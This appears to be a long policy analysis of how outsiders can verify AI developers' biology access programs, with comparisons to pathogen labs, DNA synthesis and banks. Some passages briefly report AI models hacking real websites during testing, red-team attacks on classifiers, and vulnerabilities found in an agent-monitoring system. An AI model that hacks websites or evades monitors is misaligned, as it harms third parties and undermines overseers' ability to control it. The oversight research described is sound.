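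The public sees enforcement only through selected cases and totals that cover every kind of violation. Even the selected cases can be hard to interpret. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that Anthropic intentionally restricted suspicious accounts to older models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. However, Anthropic (2026) attributes the restriction in the bird flu case to the classifiers on its stronger models, which would make it an effect of the safeguards and not a penalty. Anthropic presumably knows how its own systems work, but readers can't check its explanation against enforcement records.

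According to Leong, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon, and that the danger comes from incremental, specialized help. An outsider would therefore need to see the whole series of exchanges to judge whether an account ban was justified.

An applicant knows what the developer asked her, how long the review took and what the developer decided. She may not learn why, since OpenAI gives no detailed feedback to people it turns down for its biodefense program. Her own case also tells her little about how the program treats everyone else. For example, if OpenAI asked 5% of approved customers each year for the record of their latest access review (an invented figure), any one customer would have a 95% chance of not being asked, so hearing nothing would tell her little about whether OpenAI asks anyone. Among 60 customers,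 there would be about a 95% chance that at least one had received a request, so if none had, that would be evidence that OpenAI asks fewer than 5%. But drug companies have commercial reasons not to share this information with each other.

Much of what the public knows about failures comes from the developers themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. In August 2026, it disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months without biology classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose.

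He also points out that during Anthropic's testing, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A company can disclose only the failures it has found, so outsiders can't tell from its disclosures how many others there are.

### What government institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models, sometimes before release. In September 2025, Anthropic described how both institutes had attacked its classifiers, and OpenAI described how AISI had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards and a version of the model trained not to refuse, and AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

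Both accounts cover the models and the systems that filter their answers. Neither describes testers applying for access as a fake laboratory, or misusing an approved account to see whether anyone noticed. The institutes may have run either test without publishing it. Some US officials may also know Anthropic's vetting of biologists well, because the government helped develop the program.

When AISI tests a model that doesn't refuse, it learns how much help a dishonest exempt user could get. These tests don't show how likely such a user is to pass the vetting or escape the monitoring.

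Governments also pay specialists to build tests. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity nonprofit, announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI. The consortium will monitor how AI might expand access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio already had a CAISI contract for such evaluations. This work, too, mainly concerns what models can do.

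A government can also learn something about access programs by being a customer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, was one of the first partners in OpenAI's biodefense program, so its staff know which checks OpenAI made on them. But OpenAI already knew the laboratory was genuine, so the staff's experience would reveal little about how OpenAI treats an unknown startup.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

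On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

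Model architecture, legally privileged information and customer data remain off limits. Excluding customer data protects the privacy of Claude's users, but it also hides most of the evidence about exemptions and bans. Flagged conversations are customer data, and applications in which drug companies describe their unpublished projects probably are too.

METR might be able to read Anthropic's internal rules for approving exemptions and the company's own counts of exempt users, refusals and bans. It could then report that a rule exists, or that Anthropic has never withdrawn an exemption. But it would struggle to tell whether a particular approval or ban was right.

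METR's published reviews have so far covered subjects other than these controls. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the one about misaligned models on October 20 and the one about automated research on November 5. However, METR (2026) criticized the February report, so an evaluator with inside information will sometimes disagree in public.

Security professionals disagree about how much six METR staff can achieve at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they can't audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, he says, get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John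 Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news all week and exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for.

Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they could answer some questions from a sample. Suppose Anthropic let evaluators choose 60 exemption decisions at random. If staff had skipped a required check in 5% of all decisions, the sample would include at least one of those about 95% of the time, and a team of six could read the 60 files in a few days. Sampling is a poor way to find a rare attacker, though. If one of 1,000 approved organizations were a front, a sample of 60 would include it only 6% of the time, and the reviewer might not recognize it.

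A recent exercise at OpenAI also suggests that small teams can be useful. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior. METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that OpenAI can let outsiders attack a monitoring system and publish that they succeeded. It doesn't show how well OpenAI would catch a biologist misusing an exempt account, because the system monitors OpenAI's agents and not its customers.

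### SecureBio and the biology chapter

SecureBio, the Anthropic evaluator whose work is closest to biology safeguards, is in the lowest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

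SecureBio did a pilot review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. In October, it was reviewing the same chapter of the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterward.

SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February chapter should cover exemptions as far as the chapter discusses them. The chapter has a subsection on access controls, but Anthropic withheld some details about exemptions from the public version. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, outside reviewers read unredacted sections. If that rule applies to SecureBio's review, its staff can see what Anthropic removed, but Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed this.

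Outside checks are less likely to cover enforcement logs. CNA doesn't mention logs or the files on individual exemptions in its account of the tiers. Even METR can't see customer data, so SecureBio almost certainly can't read flagged conversations.

Someone who reviews only a chapter can also miss problems that an inspection of the program might find. The contractor gap, for example, was open when Anthropic wrote the February chapter, but according to The Next Web it became known only in the August report. A reviewer of the February chapter could have found a weak inference or a missing number, but she could not have noticed a group of users that the chapter left out unless she could ask Anthropic's engineers for a list of every account and platform where the classifiers were off.

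Anthropic's power to approve publication is in tension with SecureBio's published principles, under which SecureBio retains control of the analysis and writing in its public reports. Under these principles, developers see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information to redact, but they have no authority to hide unfavorable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

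Both sets of terms could hold at once. Anthropic might decide only whether a review appears, while SecureBio decides what is in it. SecureBio also wrote its rules for assessments of models, which may not include reviews of a company's argument. Either way, readers can put more trust in what SecureBio publishes than in anything they infer from a missing review. If the August review never appears, they won't know whether Anthropic refused permission or SecureBio had some other reason.

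It isn't publicly known who pays for the review. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding, so the review should include this information if Anthropic approves its publication. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and must not, for instance, own its shares or receive funding from it. This requirement could rule out even a payment for costs, depending on how Anthropic interprets it.

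SecureBio complements this work by testing models. It asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training to measure what the model can do if the safeguards fail. An exempt biologist gets a version between that one and the public one, so SecureBio's results set a rough upper limit on what a dishonest exempt user could obtain. SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5.

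### What Anthropic has bound itself to

Anthropic sets the terms for outside reviews in its own policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, so someone other than the executives has a say. But thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. To its credit, Anthropic arranged the work by METR and SecureBio anyway, but a company can more easily drop a voluntary review than one its overseer requested.

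Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, now lets several outside reviewers divide a report between them, provided that each unredacted part gets at least one reviewer. This makes it easier to give the biology chapter to biosecurity experts. However, reviewers could miss a problem that runs across chapters, such as a stolen login that gives someone both biology and hacking help without safeguards.

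Public Risk Reports must now indicate where Anthropic removed material, so a reader can see that something about exemptions is missing. The same version of the rules also reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all employees who had regular clearance, but now has to share it with at least 200. An employee who approves exemptions might notice a false statement about them, but only if she receives the unredacted report.

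None of these terms gives reviewers a detailed standard for judging vetting, and Anthropic has dropped the 2025 criterion of equivalent assurance. SecureBio can judge whether the overall argument about risk is convincing, but it can't find that Anthropic broke a specific rule on exemptions if the policy contains none.

### OpenAI and the other developers

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI has said it will let third parties evaluate its models. OpenAI hasn't yet publicly named an embedded evaluator for biology or said whether one could see its access applications, exemptions or monitors' alerts.

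Publication terms may matter as much as access. Reuters reported, according to CNA, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for checking how applicants are vetted, because staff who feel rushed could say so without a manager in the room.

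Both companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

At the White House on September 29, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. An auditor appointed under it could in principle examine vetted access at Google DeepMind, which has the least clear rules for biologists of any company with such a program. No signatory has published an audit plan that includes a vetted access program.

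### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risk and use third parties to assess them. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law.

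A developer that relies on vetting could hardly describe its safeguards without mentioning it, but the law doesn't require the developer to publish its criteria, count its exemptions or report how many accounts it banned. The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe the kind of material it removed and explain why.

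SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements may do more to keep companies honest about vetting. If a company claimed to review every exempt organization each year and didn't, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the ban also gives companies a reason to publish fewer specifics, because vaguer claims are safer for them. Someone, most likely an employee, would also have to discover that the claim was false, and the law protects employees who report certain serious dangers.

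SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but for biology that category covers only harm that has already occurred. If a thief used a vaccine company's exempt account for three months and the developer cut him off before anybody got hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. Near misses like this are the best evidence of whether vetting and monitoring work.

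New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's SB 53 in focusing on a published framework and incident reports rather than records of who received an exemption. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Auditors could examine evidence that published frameworks leave out, such as a developer's application files. If they judge each developer against its own framework, a company that promises only "access controls" will pass far more easily than one that promises to verify each laboratory's biosafety approval, so companies could be penalized for making more precise promises. The public would learn the results only as far as the developer or the state published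 them.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying, is the only one of these rules that addresses vetting directly. It lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

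Signatories to the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model that describes their safeguards and the limitations of these. The AI Office can also request further documents, and it has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. In principle, this makes it better placed than any other outsider to ask OpenAI how many biology applicants it refused, or to ask Google whether its trusted researchers get a model that refuses less. The answers would normally stay confidential, because the code calls for published summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate the risk, and lets companies leave out sensitive material.

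SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code do not require developers to publish their vetting criteria or how many biology-related enforcement actions they take.

### What outsiders can check at each developer

In this table, "public" means that anyone can read the information, and "SecureBio" means that Anthropic may have shown it to that reviewer. "Unknown" means that no outsider is publicly known to have access, although a government may have obtained some of it in confidence.

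| Developer | How vetting works | How exemptions are granted | How often enforcement happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public: an outline for biology, detailed rules for cybersecurity. SecureBio: possibly more | Public: some numbers of exempt users from February 2026. SecureBio: possibly the redacted details. Unknown: refusals and withdrawals | Public: bans of all kinds together, and five biology cases. Unknown: biology bans and referrals |
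| OpenAI | Public: application forms and legal terms. Unknown: how staff check the answers | Public: the types of access and some partners' names. Unknown: approvals, refusals and withdrawals | Public: a newspaper's account of hundreds of users. Unknown: OpenAI's own biology count |
| Google DeepMind | Public: rules for cybersecurity. Unknown: rules for biology | Public: the number of biosecurity partnerships. Unknown: whether partners get a model that refuses less | Unknown for biology |
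| xAI | Unknown, including whether it vets anyone | Unknown | Unknown for biology |
| Meta | Unknown, including whether it vets anyone | Unknown | Unknown for biology |

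## What would a checkable access program look like?

In other fields, the public, or at least inspectors, can learn much of what outsiders can't learn about AI developers' vetting. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and banks all vet people before trusting them with something that could cause harm.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

In the United States, an organization must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. Each person who will have access also needs approval, which depends on a security risk assessment by the FBI. The FBI searches records electronically for legal bars, such as being in the country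 unlawfully, so a malicious scientist with a clean record would pass.

The program's staff also inspect laboratories, which must get permission before transferring an agent and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people. That year the program approved seven new registrations, carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people from access. It suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one organization to investigators for possible penalties and notified the FBI of 14 matters.

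According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic allowed a single life sciences company 10,000 exemptions, which is more than the number of approved people in the government program. A vial of anthrax is much more dangerous than an answer from a chatbot, so the two programs don't need equally strict checks. But the government program evidently manages to count its thousands of users and report the total every year.

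The Federal Select Agent Program also publishes how quickly it issues inspection reports. It issued all 197 of its final reports for 2024 within its target of 30 business days. In 2025 it met the target for only 88% of 164 reports, with an average of 19 business days. A company free to choose its own statistics might have left out the 2025 figures.

Laboratories can also find out roughly how the program will treat a violation. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains how it grades violations and how the grades relate to its enforcement options. The list of examples is deliberately incomplete. Anthropic could publish a similar scale for violations by its customers.

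The Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003 but did not release its first annual report until June 2016, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). AI developers' biology access programs are much younger, but a company can count its own customers from the first day.

Inspections can also miss a serious problem for years. In 2015 the US Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out supposedly dead anthrax samples that contained live spores. Nearly 200 laboratories and contractors had received them since 2004. A company uncovered the problem by growing bacteria from a sample it had received, which was a more direct test than reading Dugway's procedures.

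### Companies that sell synthetic DNA

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how DNA-synthesis companies usually check their customers. If the ordered sequence is harmless, the company confirms that the customer belongs to an institution. If it resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company often asks for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer.

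The companies do these checks themselves. The industry's main consortium publishes the protocol that its members promise to follow, but US law doesn't require screening, so the companies have no equivalent of the Select Agent Program's inspectors. They also generally don't publish how many orders they refuse.

In 2024, a group at MIT reported that it had tested compliance by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped them. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed this, because many of the companies could truthfully have said that they screened their orders.

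Other researchers tested the screening tools by using generative AI to redesign harmful proteins into variants that the tools missed, according to NTI. After a joint effort to patch the tools, detection rose to 72% on average, and to 97% for the variants most likely to still work. Some of the study's data could help people evade screening, so Microsoft and a biosecurity organization restricted it to vetted users. Testers of AI safeguards may have to withhold some of their methods in the same way.

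### Banks

Banks check who their customers are and whether later transactions fit what they know about each customer. They must also report suspicious activity to the government. In the US, agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examine the banks. The examiners check a sample of customer files and transactions to see whether the bank identified the customer, followed its own procedures and reported what it should have. Their manual and most formal penalties are public, but their examination reports are confidential.

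Because of this confidentiality, the public may not hear about a problem the examiners already know about. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US to charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years, and that regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring.

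In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier know-your-customer scheme for biological AI tools, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filters suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. If developers copied the rules for banks but not regulators' examinations of them, outsiders would still have to rely on the companies' word.

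### RAND's strategy: access is one layer

In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through managed access programs, which are much the same as trusted access programs. Another would expand screening of the materials needed for a weapon and the people who buy them. Three would deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two would detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs.

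RAND expects access controls to work mainly against individuals with few resources. Better-resourced groups such as states "might be immune to access controls," according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reproduces RAND's main findings. So a developer worried about state programs, as Anthropic said it was in August, can't rely on vetting alone to support its claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

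RAND recommends pooling warning signs. An attacker who questions several models and buys materials from separate suppliers leaves traces that look ambiguous until somebody combines them. Developers could also share information about applicants, which might reveal that three developers had refused the same applicant. That would require an organization they all trusted, and some protection for honest applicants whom one company had refused by mistake.

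Guerra, the lead author, told RAND that the task is to define precisely who a legitimate user is and then give those people the most powerful tools. She cites the rules on access to human genome data as a precedent. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Guerra would also tier access to the biological datasets most open to misuse.

### NTI's framework: who counts as legitimate

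Drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, Carter and Butchello turn the idea of a legitimate user into specific checks. Their framework sorts specialized biological AI tools into four risk levels. The checks depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user downloads the whole model or uses it on the developer's servers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks for hosted use | Checks for downloading the model |
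|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
| 2: low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | None | Email or phone number, plus affiliation with a relevant institution or group |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Email or phone number, plus affiliation | Also a firmer identity check, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access |
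| 4: high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | The same checks as for downloading at level 3 | Also evidence of a specific project, such as a grant or a colleague's confirmation |

Hosted use gets lighter checks because the host can monitor it and keep the safeguards in place. To use a level 4 tool on its developer's servers, the postdoc might show an ID or join a video call, point to her publications and explain why she needs the tool. She would need a grant for a particular project only if she wanted to download the model. For risky orders, DNA companies often ask for more than the framework requires even at level 4, perhaps because they ship physical material.

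The framework also addresses fairness. Measures of legitimacy tend to favor well-funded, established institutions, so Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision. Flexibility makes a program harder to audit, because two reviewers can reach different decisions without either breaking a rule. A developer could reduce that problem by requiring reviewers to record their reasons.

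These levels are hard to apply to a general chatbot because the same model answers homework questions and questions about dangerous viruses. The developer would have to assign levels to subjects instead of tools.

### Access by subject: how the scheme works

Wybitul's access-control proposal does exactly this. The scheme has four steps.

1. The developer works with experts to divide sensitive knowledge into categories. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating special equipment. The experts grade each part by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes.
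2. The developer chooses a verification for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs none, protocols for CRISPR gene editing need an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification. He puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user.
3. While the model is producing an answer, the system determines which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up whether the user has the credential for that category. If she doesn't, it refuses and tells her which verification she needs. If it is unsure about the category, it may let the model finish but log more and review the answer before she sees it.

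The third step is the hardest technically. Wybitul considers three approaches. In one, the developer trains separate models with different knowledge, which would be robust but could mean maintaining dozens of them. In another, the developer uses classifiers like those that developers already run, but a classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference.

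Wybitul's new idea is to store each category of knowledge in its own small module inside the model. The developer would first remove the sensitive knowledge and then train a new model that holds it only in these modules. If a question about viruses activated the virology module, an outside mechanism would check whether the user was authorized and stop the model if not. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this when he proposed it.

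The scheme would also make auditing easier, although Wybitul doesn't propose it for that reason. Each exemption would be a database entry linking a user to a category, so an auditor could count exemptions by subject and look for entries without a matching credential.

An auditor would need to know that nobody had edited the database before the audit. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records for tools that design biological sequences. One technique is hash chaining, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to any record breaks the chain. The same technique would work for records of exemptions. Berke and colleagues say the technology is mature and the bigger obstacles are institutional, including a shortage of people to review the records and act on them.

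### Six disclosures and tests

The other fields and the proposals for AI suggest six things that would let outsiders check a trusted access program.

| Disclosure or test | Question it would answer | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of applicants, approvals, refusals and revocations, counting both organizations and users | Does the vetting turn anyone away, and how many people have exemptions? | The public, every year |
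| Published criteria | Could an applicant predict the decision, and would two reviewers agree on it? | The public, except for warning signs |
| Trial applications by an auditor under a false identity | How often does an impostor get approved? | The public for the result, the auditor for the method |
| Sampled review of exempt accounts | Do approved users do what they said they would, and what does monitoring miss? | The auditor, with a public summary |
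| Time from flag to action | How much help could a misuser get before the developer stepped in? | The public |
| Bans split by domain | How often does enforcement concern biology? | The public, in ranges if the numbers are small |

Trial applications by an auditor would supply the most clearly missing evidence, because no developer has published a test of its biology vetting. The auditor would need written permission from a senior executive, since a false answer breaches terms such as OpenAI's. The staff who review applications must not know about the test. To avoid forging documents, the auditor could send a real person with a real ID to apply for an invented laboratory. If the application succeeded, the auditor could ask prepared questions that are suspicious but harmless and see whether the monitors reacted.

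Even if a developer refused all 30 trial applications from impostors, the true success rate for such impostors could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting that limit down to 1% would take about 300 applications, which might be more than the program receives from real customers. A small test can therefore expose weak vetting but can't prove that vetting is strong. It also wouldn't measure the danger from a malicious employee of a genuine institution, or from a state that runs a real laboratory as a front.

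An auditor reviewing exempt accounts should choose some at random from those that never set off an alert, because a sample of flagged accounts shows only how staff handle alerts. For each account, the auditor would compare the approved purpose with what the user asked. METR could not do this today because its current access to Anthropic excludes customer data.

A developer should publish its slowest times to action as well as the average, because an average can obscure the cases that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer acted within one day in nine cases and took 60 days in the tenth. The average would be about seven days and the median one day, but the tenth user would have had two months of help from the model. The developer should also count from the first alert instead of from when a person opened the case.

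Ban figures should count an account under every rule it broke. Otherwise some biology cases would be counted only under other categories, as Anthropic's two toxin cases might have been.

The record should also include incidents that a developer stopped in time. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, which would build on existing systems such as the Select Agent Program's reports. The paper also recommends requiring biosafety certifications or assurances before anyone gets managed access to models with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities. An auditor can verify a certificate more easily than an applicant's general description of its safety culture.

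### Objections to disclosure

Developers have reasons not to publish all of this, and showing it to an auditor instead would address some of their concerns. But under confidential inspection, a problem can continue for years after inspectors notice it, as it did at TD Bank. An auditor should at least be free to publish which tests it ran and whether the developer passed.

Whether publishing a criterion helps impostors depends on the criterion. If applicants know that the developer will phone their institution's biosafety officer on a number it looks up itself, an impostor still needs a biosafety officer at that number. If they know that the developer distrusts companies less than a year old, an impostor can buy an older one. The first criterion can be public, but the second should go only to the auditor. If the developer shared all its criteria only with the auditor, impostors would learn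 less, but honest applicants wouldn't know whether to apply and outside experts couldn't criticize the standard.

Customers have a right to confidentiality, and their questions may reveal an unpatented drug, so nobody should publish them. Having an auditor read the records privately, as bank examiners read customers' files, addresses most of this concern. The developer could remove names, let the auditor read the records only at the developer's offices, and provide for the review in exempt customers' contracts.

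Some risk remains because an auditor also sees the data, and it matters who the auditor works for. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. These scientists might accept a private auditor more readily than a government one. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold totals, because they don't reveal anyone's questions.

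**Small counts may identify institutions.** If a program had three participants and one lost access, people in the field might guess which. Frequent updates also make guessing easier, for example if the total rises from 40 to 41 in the week that a company announces a new AI project. An auditor could see the exact figures without this risk, but a developer can publish most totals if it reports once a year and writes "fewer than five" where needed. The Select Agent Program publishes counts as low as one. Breakdowns by country or type of project are more revealing, so developers may have to share them only with the auditor.

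Targets for bans distort behavior. A developer that wants to look vigilant could ban people on weak evidence, and one that wants its model to look safe could issue warnings instead of bans. Banks similarly tend to report doubtful transactions to protect themselves from penalties. Reviewers can also meet speed targets by closing difficult cases too early.

If an auditor judges a developer by its ban figures, the developer has a reason to improve the number instead of the decisions, even if only the auditor sees the figures. It would be better to set no target for bans and have the auditor recheck a random sample of both bans and cleared cases. Mistaken bans and misusers whom reviewers had cleared would then both count against the developer.
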